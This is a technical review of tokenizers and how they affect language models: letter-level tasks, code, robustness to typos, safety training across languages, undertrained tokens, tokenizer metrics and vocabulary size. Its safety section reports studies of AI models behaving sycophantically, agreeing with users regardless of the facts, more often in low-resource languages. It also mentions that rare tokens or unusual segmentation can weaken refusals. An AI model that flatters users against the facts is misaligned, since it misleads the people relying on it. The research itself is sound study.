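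Larger models are better at spelling tokens and counting characters. In preliminary trials for *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), models with about 3 billion parameters could not reliably spell their own tokens, so the study used models of about 7 billion. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight current open models could count the characters in English words and random strings. With four examples in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 was right 69.8% of the time at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion.

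Larni and colleagues also found that accuracy without reasoning fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. They blame the tokenizer, but words with more tokens are usually longer, and the letters in longer words are harder to count. Their comparison with random strings of the same length is better evidence. Random strings split into shorter tokens, about 1.9 characters each compared with 3.2 for English, so more of their letters are visible to the model. The effect is real but absent from most of the comparisons. Of 197 across all the tasks, 25 showed a significant difference, and random strings were easier in 23 of those.

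Reasoning does not always help with letter-level tasks. Qwen3.6-27B recognized palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. The hardest task was to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model, gpt-oss-20b, succeeded 6.75% of the time. A model would have to add up the lengths of hundreds of tokens to find the right place, a skill it can't practice on short words.

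Counting is difficult for reasons besides tokenization. *CharBench* (2025) found that when models count how often a letter occurs in a word, their accuracy depends more on the number of occurrences than on how the tokenizer splits the word. This fits the best-known failure, miscounting the three *r*s in *strawberry*.

The clearest evidence that tokens hide letters from models comes from models trained without tokens. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) compares models that read single bytes with models that use an ordinary vocabulary, trained on about the same amount of text. On CUTE, a test of spelling and rearranging letters, the ordinary models improved from 69.9% at 200 million parameters to 80.8% at 3 billion, while the smallest byte model scored 99.2%. The byte models also do more computation on the same text and have some extra components, but neither difference seems likely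 to explain so large a gap.

It is less clear that spelling matters for anything else. Lopardo and colleagues checked whether TokSuite models that did well on letter-level tasks also did well in general. Of seven groups of such tasks, only one correlated significantly with average performance, and it consisted of 40 questions in Farsi. They doubt that developers should use such tasks to choose tokenizers. But with only 14 models, they could have missed a moderate correlation.

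*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), however, reports that adding information about a token's letters to its embedding improved results on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection to spelling. This information may therefore help a model even if spelling scores are a poor way to choose between tokenizers.

Scale has made up for most of the tokenizer's effect on tasks involving single words, and a model with a code tool can count letters with one line of code. Finding text by character position remains unsolved without such a tool.

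### Code and characters that a tokenizer cannot represent

Indented code used to take many tokens because GPT-2's tokenizer used roughly one for each space. OpenAI solved this for Codex by adding entries to the vocabulary, so the model did not have to compensate.

Developers still handle whitespace in different ways. GPT-4o's rules treat all whitespace as one class, while the Claude rules that Meister and colleagues reconstructed group spaces, tabs and line breaks separately. It is hard to say whether either approach makes a model better at programming. Altıntaş and colleagues left code out of their tests because models with about a billion parameters performed too inconsistently on it.

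A missing character does far more damage. The tokenizer of T5, a Google model from 2020, can't represent curly braces, which languages such as C and Java use to mark blocks of code. As a result, T5 can't tell an opening brace from a closing one or write either. More training or a larger model would not help, because the tokenizer discards the braces before the model receives the text. Byte fallback prevents this loss.

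Some tokenizers still discard information on purpose. XGLM's tokenizer first normalizes text, converting unusual forms of a character to the plain form. Bold or circled letters become ordinary ones, which are easier to read, but a superscript 2 also becomes an ordinary 2, so *x²* and *x2* become identical. The model also can't produce the original characters.

### Typos, accents and styled text

Altıntaş and colleagues tested how well their 14 models handled altered text. They started with 40 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. Native speakers translated these into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, then added realistic changes, such as typos, missing accents or text typed on the wrong keyboard. Two further sets covered basic arithmetic (20 questions) and science and engineering (44 questions).

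The table shows how much accuracy a model lost, as a percentage of its original accuracy. For example, a model that fell from 80% to 60% lost 25%.

| Change to the text | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 11% | 4% (ByT5) | 18% (Tekken) |
| Typos, scanning and spacing errors, English | 15% | 10% (TokenMonster) | 19% (Aya) |
| The same, other languages | 21% | 18% (three models) | 25% (Gemma 2, Aya) |
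| Wrong keyboard or Latin spelling, other languages | 31% | 23% (TokenMonster) | 36% (Qwen 3) |
| Accents and vowel marks, other languages | 44% | 33% (TokenMonster) | 55% (Llama 3.2) |
| Formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language | 22% | 14% (mBERT) | 29% (XGLM) |
| Scientific diagrams and notation | 28% | 10% (TokenMonster) | 43% (Tekken) |
| Styled characters | 53% | 11% (XGLM) | 61% (Comma, mBERT) |
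| Average | 24% | 17% (TokenMonster) | 27% (Tekken) |

(Tekken is Mistral's tokenizer, and Aya is a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere.)

A small error can change every token in a phrase. If someone leaves out the space in the Turkish *gün sayısı* ("number of days"), Llama 3.2's tokenizer produces *gü*, *ns*, *ay* and *ısı*, none of which matches either original word. In ByT5's input, the same mistake removes one byte and leaves the others unchanged.

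TokenMonster held up best overall, despite a vocabulary of 32,000 entries built only from English. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this is because it limits how many ways the same word can be split. For example, it does not have separate entries for *hello* with and without a space in front, as many tokenizers do.

But TokenMonster also started from the lowest accuracy. Losing 17% of its 76% leaves about 63%, and losing 26% of Llama 3.2's 87% leaves about 64%. By this rough calculation, users who make typos would get about as many correct answers from either model.

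The other 13 tokenizers are close together, with average losses between 22% and 27%. The kind of change to the text affects the loss much more than the choice among these 13. ByT5 is no better than average on accents and styled characters, where it lost 44% and 53%. Splitting words into unfamiliar tokens can't be the main cause of those losses, since ByT5 has no such tokens. The models probably saw too little of such text in training. XGLM avoided most of the loss on styled characters only because its tokenizer removes the styling.

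Scale has helped little so far. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the average loss was 26% at both 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% at 7 billion. The largest model answered more of the altered questions correctly, but mainly because it was better at the original ones. Altıntaş and colleagues also tested larger models from commercial developers, trained on far more text, and found only modest improvements.

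## Does the tokenizer affect how well safety training works?

Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to disagree with users who are wrong. It comes after pretraining, uses far less text, and is mostly in English. The tokenizer could weaken it in several ways. What the model learns in English may carry over less well to languages that the tokenizer splits into many small tokens. Some tokens are so rare in training that the model never learns how to respond to them. Safety training also shows the model only one way of splitting each text, so the model may not apply what it learned when the same text is split differently.

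The evidence is strongest for rare tokens, which clearly cause faulty behaviour but seldom come up in ordinary use. For languages that tokenizers split into many pieces, researchers have found strong correlations but haven't run the experiment needed to show that the splitting is a cause. For unusual ways of splitting text, researchers have mostly measured general ability instead of safety.

### Languages that split into many small tokens

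In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. They used 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, from diet to illegal activities, in 38 languages, or 188,100 prompts per model. Translation models produced the non-English versions, and two bilingual reviewers per language checked samples.

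Models often write poor text in rare languages, which makes their answers hard to grade, so the models in this study did not write any. Each prompt came with two fixed replies, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused. For a reply of N tokens, the researchers calculated the average log-probability per token:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

If the agreeing reply had the higher score, the model counted as sycophantic on that prompt.

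| Sycophancy rate | High-resource (19 languages) | Low-resource (14) | "Zero-shot" (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

("Zero-shot" languages are almost absent from instruction tuning. Here they are Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia.)

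Every model was more sycophantic in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones. The gap was about as large on dangerous topics as on harmless ones, so safety training did not give extra protection where it matters most. For Qwen 2.5, the gap was 19.8 percentage points on topics such as illegal activities and drug use, and 18.2 points on neutral topics.

The size of the increase is harder to interpret. A model that couldn't understand Khmer would prefer each reply about half the time, and the zero-shot rates lie between 35% and 57%, so part of the increase may come from models that don't understand the text. Some models exceeded 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which guessing alone would not produce. But in the published examples, the agreeing reply repeats more of the user's wording. Language models tend to assign higher probability to repeated wording,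 so repetition may explain some of these higher rates.

Shah and colleagues call fertility, the number of tokens per word, a "core mediator" of sycophancy. They report strong correlations between the two for general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. But a correlation across languages can't separate the effect of fertility from that of training data, because languages with little training text usually also have few vocabulary entries. Their regression can't separate them either, because it includes resource group, language family and script but not fertility. Adding family and script raised the share of variation explained from 32% to 61% for Llama 3.1. However, the 38 languages belong to 10 families and use 18 scripts, and that many categories would improve the fit to 38 data points almost regardless of the cause.

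Shah and colleagues also counted everything between two spaces as a word. This inflates fertility under almost any tokenizer for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five zero-shot languages.

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages, were hardly more sycophantic in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues first attribute this to training data, but later attribute it to the two models' tokenizers and call the result causal evidence. They say the models have both better data and better vocabularies for these languages, so the comparison can't show which one helped. They propose fertility, the average number of tokens per word, as a cause of sycophancy but do not test it.

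In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) compared fertility and training text in a single regression. They studied a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than its answers. Earlier research in English had found a direction in these activations, called the Assistant Axis, that separates how a model behaves by default, as a helpful assistant, from how it behaves when it plays a character.

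Yoo and colleagues worked out this axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model. In each language, they asked the model 50 translated questions, both with no instructions and while it played 30 roles, such as a doctor, a hacker or a genie.

They averaged the activations for the default answers and subtracted the average for the in-character answers. The length of the resulting vector shows how far apart the two kinds of behaviour are, and its direction shows what distinguishes them.

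Cosine similarity to the English axis, where 1 means identical directions, ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and averaged 0.743. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili runs had 0.886, so random variation is unlikely to explain the low Swahili figure.

They used each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to estimate how much training text it had. They measured fertility in tokens per character because four of the languages don't separate words with spaces.

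| | Length of the axis | Similarity to the English axis |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with web share | 0.904 | 0.774 |
| Rank correlation with fertility | −0.755 | −0.875 |
| Web share, with both in the regression | 0.758 (p < 0.001) | 0.485 (p = 0.002) |
| Fertility, with both in the regression | not significant (p = 0.544) | −0.429 (p = 0.005) |

Web share therefore explains the link between fertility and axis length. It only partly explains the link between fertility and similarity, where fertility still has a coefficient almost as large as web share's.

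The remaining link could exist even if the tokenizer had no effect on the persona. Web share is only a rough guide to what Alibaba trained Qwen on, and fertility may be a better one, since the text used to build the tokenizer probably resembled the training text. Chinese may also strengthen the link. It takes many tokens per character, and its axis is unusually different from the English one (0.621) for a language with so much text, which Yoo and colleagues suspect is due to training specific to Chinese. On the 26 languages that separate words with spaces, with fertility measured per word, the coefficient of web share for similarity was higher, at 0.649.

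The method could also produce such a link. The researchers averaged activations over all tokens in an answer, and they note that many small tokens with little meaning could distort the average. They repeated their main results on two other models but report the fertility regression only for Qwen3-32B.

A simpler explanation for unsafe answers in some languages would be that the tokenizer loses characters. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, checked this for 12 South Asian languages. They asked ten models 500 questions in each language, on subjects such as caste, religion and health, and GPT-4o labelled the 60,000 answers as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. A model's answers to the same question got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This is a strict measure, because even if the label in each language matched the usual one 84% of the time, all 12 would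 match only about 12% of the time.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri then ran 5,000 of the translated questions through the tokenizers of two older multilingual models, IndicBERT and XLM-R. Neither produced any unknown tokens, so missing characters probably do not explain the differences. But none of the ten models uses either tokenizer, and the test doesn't rule out fragmentation. The two tokenizers averaged only 1.3 and 1.5 tokens per word, whereas o200k, which GPT-4o mini uses, needs five times as many tokens for Odia as for English. Odia and Punjabi were among the languages with the most ambiguous answers and refusals, and both need many more tokens than English under o200k. They also have relatively little training text, so the effects of fragmentation and scarce training text are hard to separate here too.

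### Tokens that a model never learned

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains that a token is undertrained when its string is common enough in the tokenizer's sample to get its own entry, but too rare in the model's training text for the model to learn a useful embedding. A single document can be enough to create such a token. Land and Bartolo traced several in StarCoder2, an open programming model, to one file of word-game solutions sorted by dialect. A token that hardly occurs in pretraining is also unlikely to occur in the much smaller set of conversations used for safety training.

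Land and Bartolo developed a way to find these tokens from a model's weights. If a model has separate input and output matrices, the input row of a token that never appears gets no useful updates. It stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so an unusually short row is a warning sign. If the model uses one matrix for both, they look at the output side instead. At every training step, the model learns to lower the scores of tokens that did not come next, which pushes all the unused tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and measure how far each row r points away from it:

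distance = 1 − (r · u) ÷ (|r| × |u|)

A small distance suggests an undertrained token. The most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary is then tested with prompts that would make a normal model repeat the token. If the model gives the token a probability below 1%, it is confirmed as undertrained. On OLMo, an open model with public training data, testing only this 2% found more than 90% of the tokens found by testing the whole eligible vocabulary.

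Their 2024 results show what happens when developers reuse a tokenizer with different training text:

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed undertrained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 178 |

EleutherAI built the GPT-NeoX tokenizer from the same text that it used to train the model, and only ten tokens failed. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer but trained their model on different text, and 178 failed. The models differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits the proposed cause well.

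Faulty vocabulary entries can also spread between companies. The token *ForCanBeConverted*, a fragment of programming code, is in OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary. Land and Bartolo found it undertrained in Qwen1.5, StableLM2 and Llama 3, whose developers all built on that vocabulary. OpenAI's own models before GPT-4o also mishandled many such tokens, either making up a different string and failing to distinguish it from the original, or repeating text endlessly.

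Changing the tokenizer removes old faults but can introduce new ones. Some tokens that confused Claude 2.1 had no effect on Claude 3, which apparently had a new tokenizer. OpenAI's move to o200k added phrases that seem to come from Chinese advertising, such as the name of a lottery app. Land and Bartolo found these among the undertrained tokens of the GPT-4o models. GPT-5 and gpt-oss share o200k's ordinary vocabulary, so they inherited the same entries. How badly each model handles them depends on its own training text, and a later model may have seen the phrases more often.

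*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, a 2026 paper on tokenizer design, criticizes developers for seldom identifying undertrained tokens. The problem persists. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports of faulty tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. In each model, between 11.9% and 19.5% of entries failed at least one task. The failure rate was 12.50% for Qwen3.6-27B and 11.86% for the later Qwen3.8-27B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

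These figures are far higher than the 0.1 to 1% that Land and Bartolo typically found, mainly because the test is broader. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. On repetition alone, about 7% of entries failed in both Qwen models, and that figure includes fragments of characters, which Land and Bartolo excluded. Failure rates also depend on the model as well as the vocabulary. With the same tokenizer, Llama 3.1 failed on 17.2% of entries at 8 billion parameters and 12.4% at 70 billion.

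For example, when asked about *fortawesome*, a name connected with an icon library, a model described a game about building forts. When the name had a space in the middle, the model correctly described the library. Tang and colleagues repaired such failures without changing the text or the model's weights. They replaced the faulty token with other tokens that spell the same string, choosing the replacement that worked best in tests. On average, this fixed 85.1% of the faulty tokens. In a separate test on five models, it raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8% on tasks such as copying a string or answering a question about a name.

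This is good evidence that the token itself caused the errors, because the text and the weights stayed the same. But it mostly concerns ordinary errors, so it is weaker evidence about safety. The strings are also rare by definition, so a typical conversation will contain few of the worst ones.

The tokenizer's design can reduce the number of undertrained tokens from the start. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two models of about a billion parameters whose tokenizers share the first 90% of their vocabulary. One tokenizer filled the last 10% with more pieces of words, and the other with tokens that span several words. The second tokenizer had far fewer tokens that looked undertrained, although the comparison relied on embeddings and did not test the models' behaviour.

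### The same text in different pieces

A tokenizer always splits a given text into the same tokens, and safety training uses only that split. If what a model learns in safety training depends on those particular tokens, it might not apply when the same words are split differently. Text that users type normally gets the usual split, but a typo can change several tokens at once. A developer who alters the vocabulary of a finished model also changes how ordinary text is split, which might weaken the model's refusals.

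*Broken Tokens?* tested how well three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters handle segmentations that were absent from their training. The table shows the average share of normal performance they kept across 20 English benchmarks.

| | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The ability to sensibly answer questions split into unusual tokens appears during instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to respond to requests. When a question was split into single characters, models that had only been pretrained produced garbled text with odd spellings. But they could still recognize the words. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B repeated unusually segmented words correctly 90.8% of the time, about as often as the instruction-tuned version (92.0%).

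Both versions were close to chance when asked to tell an unusually segmented word from a real misspelling. The proposed explanation is that the model treats the text as full of spelling mistakes. A pretrained model then continues in the same style and makes mistakes of its own, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply fluently however the user writes.

In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on instructions and measured what share of the words in its answers were common English words. The share was 0.786 with the usual special markers between question and answer, but fell to 0.070 without any separation. Simple labels for the question and the answer worked about as well as the special markers, so the model mainly needs the answer to be marked as a separate turn.

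This is mildly encouraging for safety because it shows that behaviour learned by fine-tuning on the usual segmentation can carry over to other segmentations. But a model that keeps its ability to answer questions may not keep its tendency to refuse some of them. Tang and colleagues, along with work cited in *Broken Tokens?*, report that undertrained tokens and unusual segmentations can make unsafe answers more likely.

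This robustness is also weaker outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three models on six tasks covering 27 languages. With random segmentations, Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% of its average performance, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8%. Performance tended to fall more in languages whose text normally splits into more tokens.

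Longer input does not fully explain the loss. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one of the tests using only segmentations within 5% of the usual length, and most of the gap remained, so where the text is split also matters. But they did not separate the effects of vocabulary, training data and language. They also left nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, out of the main analysis because Qwen's tokenizer already splits text in those languages almost into single characters, which leaves little room for a different segmentation.

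The loss was somewhat smaller for larger models. On question answering, it fell from 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Extra training on varied segmentations helped less than Ghosh and Jyothi suggest. After fine-tuning on 30 copies of each English training question, each segmented differently, Qwen3 8B answered more questions correctly under both usual and random segmentations, but the relative loss from random segmentation hardly changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%. When the 30 copies all used the usual segmentation, it rose to 9.4%.

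### How to separate the tokenizer from the data

A researcher could settle the question about fragmented languages by varying the tokenizer and the training text independently. For Tamil, this would take four models, one for each combination of tokenizer (few or many Tamil entries) and training text (a little or a lot of Tamil). All four would then get the same safety training in English and answer the same requests in English and Tamil.

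If fragmentation weakens safety training, the models with few Tamil entries should show a larger gap between the two languages at both amounts of Tamil text. If only the data matters, the gap should depend on the amount of text and not on the tokenizer. The requests would need to include some harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything in Tamil has not learned to recognize harm.

The researcher would also have to measure how well each model understands Tamil, because a model that understands a request less well may refuse it less reliably for that reason alone. In the experiments by Meister and colleagues, a tokenizer with many more Tamil entries made the model worse at predicting Tamil. Yoo and colleagues likewise call for controlled experiments that vary the pretraining and post-training data in each language.

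Meister and colleagues have already trained some of the necessary models, varying how many languages the tokenizer's training sample covered while keeping the mix of text used to train the models the same. Giving these models the same English safety training would be a first test of the tokenizer's effect that requires no new pretraining, although models this small may be too weak to learn reliable refusals in any language.

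## Can developers tell in advance which tokenizer will be better?

Developers have to choose a tokenizer before the training run that would show its effects. Training a full-sized model with each candidate would multiply the largest cost of the project, and even small test models can take days or weeks to train. Running a tokenizer over a sample of text takes seconds, so researchers have looked for ways to predict how good a model will be from only the tokenizer and a text sample.

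Tokenizer metrics can predict bits per byte (BPB, where lower is better) within one training setup, once someone has trained many models in that setup. There is little evidence so far that they can predict more than that. Two studies from October 2026 reached different but mostly compatible results. Meister and colleagues combined nine metrics and correctly predicted which tokenizer would give the lower BPB for 89% of pairs. Lopardo and colleagues tested 29 metrics and found none that reliably predicts benchmark scores.

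### What the metrics measure

The toy vocabulary from the first section illustrates the main metrics. Its sample has 16 words and 95 symbols. After five merges, the vocabulary has 16 entries and the sample takes 54 tokens.

Compression is the amount of text per token, here 95 ÷ 54 = 1.76 symbols, though researchers usually count bytes instead. Fertility is the number of tokens per word, here 3.4, and it generally falls as compression rises.

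Vocabulary use is the share of entries that occur at least once in the text as separate tokens. Only nine of the 16 entries (56%) do. The other seven, such as *es* and the single letter *l*, appear only inside longer tokens.

Rényi efficiency measures how evenly a text uses the vocabulary. In its most common version, with p₁, p₂ and so on for each token's share of the text, the formula is:

Rényi efficiency = log₂(1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …)) ÷ log₂ V

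The result is 1 if all V tokens are equally common and falls towards 0 if a few tokens dominate. In the toy sample, the squared shares add up to 0.131, which gives 2.93 ÷ 4 = 0.73. Before any merges, it was 0.87. The merges therefore improved compression but lowered Rényi efficiency, so a developer who wanted both to be high would have conflicting evidence about whether to make them.

MorphScore compares a tokenizer's cuts with the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. The toy tokenizer correctly cuts *lowest* into *low* and *est·*. It cuts *newest* into *n*, *e*, *w* and *est·*, which includes the one correct cut, so recall is 100%. But the other two cuts are wrong, so precision is 33%. Cutting every word into single letters would always give perfect recall, so this metric conflicts with compression.

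Some of these metrics had failed before 2026. As *TokEval* recounts, Zouhar and colleagues found in 2023 that Rényi efficiency correlated closely with the quality of machine translation. A year later, Cognetta and colleagues built tokenizers whose Rényi efficiency they could raise as far as they liked while the models got worse. A metric with this weakness may still help rank ordinary tokenizers, but it's a bad target to optimize when designing new ones.

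### Two studies, two kinds of prediction

Lopardo and colleagues took 27 metrics from earlier work, added two of their own and compared them with the benchmark scores of their 159 models. Nineteen of the 29 metrics correlated significantly with the scores, but only weakly. The strongest correlation, 0.27, was for the number of vocabulary entries that begin with a space, and it accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. No pair of metrics explained more than 9% of the variation. Almost every metric had a moderate positive correlation with one benchmark and a moderate negative correlation with another.

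A smaller study could easily have misjudged one of the new metrics, which measures whether the characters inside a token belong together and whether the token's edges fall at natural breaks. Among the TokSuite models, its correlation with average English performance was −0.85, stronger than any earlier metric's, though the sign was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In the models they trained themselves, the metric did not correlate significantly with performance in any language.

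Meister and colleagues asked the easier question of which of two tokenizers would give the lower BPB. They fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two tokenizers on nine metrics: compression, fertility, vocabulary use, Rényi efficiency, three measures of how varied the tokens and their combinations are, and two measures of how often the tokenizer splits a character. To test the predictions on unfamiliar designs, they sorted their 54 tokenizers into 42 families of close relatives and left one family at a time out of the fitting.

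| Basis for the ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common order | 56.5% |
| Nine metrics, one value per tokenizer | 73.5% |
| Nine metrics, measured in each of 31 languages | 89.0% |
| Variety of token pairs only, in each of 31 languages | 90.9% |
| BPB of smaller models (17 tokenizers only) | 83.1% to 87.5% |

Most of the improvement came from measuring each language separately. Two tokenizers can have the same average compression but treat Korean very differently, which a single value per tokenizer doesn't show. The useful metrics also differ between languages. Higher Rényi efficiency was clearly associated with better BPB in Greek (a correlation of −0.72) but not in Tamil (+0.17). In Tamil, tokenizers with better compression tended to have worse BPB, the reverse of the average pattern.

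The researchers recommend using all nine metrics, even though the fourth row might suggest that one is enough. They tested several metrics individually, so choosing the best one afterwards would rely on hindsight.

### How far do the results conflict?

The two studies' headline figures can be put on one scale if the quantities follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0.27 would then put about 59% of pairs in the right order, and putting 89% in the right order would require a correlation of about 0.94. The gap between the studies is very large and needs an explanation.

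Much of the difference between the studies' results comes from what each tried to predict. Bits per byte (BPB) is averaged over a lot of text, so chance affects it little, but benchmark scores for small models are noisy. The smallest English models in Lopardo and colleagues' study averaged between 34.5% and 36.6%, when guessing would give 32.7%, and no metric can predict differences that are mostly luck. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because the strongest correlation fell to 0.23 when Lopardo and colleagues removed the benchmarks on which hardly any model beat chance.

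The BPB study's own benchmark results partly agree with Lopardo's. Eight of the nine metrics were related to accuracy in the expected direction on a test of grammar, four on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and none on tests of common sense and general knowledge. BPB did not reliably predict benchmark scores either. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.52 on the common-sense test, but only −0.05 on general knowledge and −0.16 on a test of what pronouns refer to, neither of which was significant. A developer who could forecast BPB perfectly would therefore still know little about scores on some benchmarks, at least for models of this size.

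Developers may also need different metrics to predict different skills. In *TokEval*, Meister found that measures of how evenly a text uses its tokens and how varied those tokens are had correlations of up to 0.80 with bits per byte (BPB), while task accuracy was related to how the tokenizer handles digits and line breaks.

The studies also differ in how varied their models are. The 89% comes from models with one architecture, one training recipe, one mix of text and vocabularies close to 128,000 entries. Lopardo's three sets of models differ in all of these, and their vocabularies range from 259 entries to about 250,000. Pooling such different models can hide a real relationship. The new metric with a correlation of −0.85 in English has a pooled correlation of zero, partly because its values are almost three times as high in Chinese and Farsi as in English, whatever the tokenizer. But pooling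 also shows whether relationships hold across settings, and mostly they did not.

Even within Meister's setup, the relationships change with the languages tested. Across the 31 training languages, tokenizers with better compression tended to have better average BPB (a correlation of −0.33). Across all 214 test languages, most of which the models had never trained on, better compression tended to go with worse BPB (+0.23). The correlations for most of the other metrics also changed sign. A tokenizer that fits the training languages closely probably has less vocabulary left for other languages.

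The 89% figure also somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. The test required only one tokenizer in each pair to come from the family left out, so the statistical model's training data usually included the other one's results. Many of the pairs are easy to rank, such as a tokenizer built from English alone against one built from 31 languages. A developer using the method to choose between two good multilingual designs would probably do worse than 89%.

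The main practical obstacle is that someone must first train models to fit the prediction to. A developer could use the published results instead of training 54 models, but nobody has shown that a prediction fitted to those results works for another architecture or mix of text. Applying that prediction unchanged to the 14 TokSuite models would be a first test that takes little compute.

Until then, developers can sensibly use the metrics to discard weak candidates and then train small models with the rest. Meister and colleagues' smallest test models used only about a fifteenth of the computation of their main ones and gave the same ranking for most pairs of tokenizers. They also recommend the metrics for screening and advise against designing tokenizers to maximize them.

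A developer can also check a tokenizer for outright faults without having to predict anything. The software described in *TokEval* runs 16 such checks, including whether every byte has a token and whether decoding restores the original text. These checks can find faults that BPB doesn't reveal. One of Meister's English-only tokenizers was accidentally missing 32 byte values, including the opening curly brace, even though its model scored 0.009 better on average BPB than the model with the repaired tokenizer.

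### Does better compression help, or just more text?

Researchers have long treated compression as the standard sign of a good tokenizer. But when models train on equal numbers of tokens, the one whose tokenizer compresses better also trains on more text. Meister estimates that 10% more text would by itself lower average bits per byte (BPB) by 0.002 to 0.004.

Meister and colleagues measured how much text each model was trained on and adjusted for it. They used four estimates of how much extra text helps, taken from runs that differed only in the amount of text. The table shows how BPB changed, within a language, when a metric rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between tokenizers and languages).

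| Metric | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Significant after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | −0.007 | −0.003 to −0.007 | with one estimate of four |
| Rényi efficiency | −0.007 | −0.003 to −0.007 | with three of four |
| Variety of token pairs | −0.008 | −0.004 to −0.008 | with all four |
| Share of characters cut in two | +0.011 | +0.010 to +0.011 | with all four |
| Fertility | +0.015 | +0.014 to +0.015 | with all four |

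Compression therefore has little clear connection with BPB beyond the effect of the extra text. Fertility remained connected with BPB, which is odd because fertility and compression measure almost the same thing. The inclusion of Chinese, Japanese and Thai may explain this, because small differences between tokenizers produce large differences in fertility when a language has no spaces between words.

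The researchers suggest that earlier studies linking compression to quality may have had the same problem, although they did not reanalyse those studies.

In 2024, Schmidt and colleagues ran a more direct test with PathPiece, a tokenizer designed purely for compression. It cuts text into the fewest tokens its vocabulary allows, but they found that fewer tokens did not reliably make a better model. Lopardo and colleagues retested many of these English models on their own benchmarks. The main PathPiece versions averaged 42% to 43%, against about 47% for ordinary BPE. However, software errors forced them to leave out the version that starts from a BPE vocabulary, so the poor scores may come from the other starting vocabularies rather than from minimizing the number of tokens.

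### How large should the vocabulary be?

The most visible change developers make from one tokenizer to the next is vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary encodes text in fewer tokens but adds rows to the embedding matrices. Each new entry is also rarer than the ones before it, so the model has fewer examples to learn it from.

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, worked out how this trade-off changes with model size. They started from a standard estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

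computation ≈ 6 × (N + V × d) × H × f(V)

N is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary, V × d is the size of the output matrix, H is the length of the training text in characters, and f(V) is the number of tokens per character. They trained tokenizers with 1,000 to about a million entries and fitted a curve to the results:

f(V) = 0.0064 × (ln V)² − 0.1581 × ln V + 1.2047

The curve shows quickly diminishing returns. Going from 8,000 to 32,000 entries saves 16% of the tokens, going on to 128,000 saves another 9%, and doubling that to 256,000 saves only 1%. (Above about 230,000 the fitted curve turns upwards, which is a flaw of the formula and not a property of tokenizers.)

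Putting these values into the first formula gives the computation needed to train each model on the same text, scaled so that the computation with a 32,000-entry vocabulary equals 100. The three models use vectors of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 numbers per token.

| Vocabulary | N = 0.5 billion | N = 7 billion | N = 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 113 | 117 | 118 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
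| 128,000 | 108 | 96 | 92 |
| 256,000 | 129 | 102 | 92 |

As the vocabulary grows, the larger matrix soon adds more compute to the small model than the shorter text saves. The matrix is such a small part of the largest model's total that a vocabulary of 256,000 entries takes no more compute than one of 128,000.

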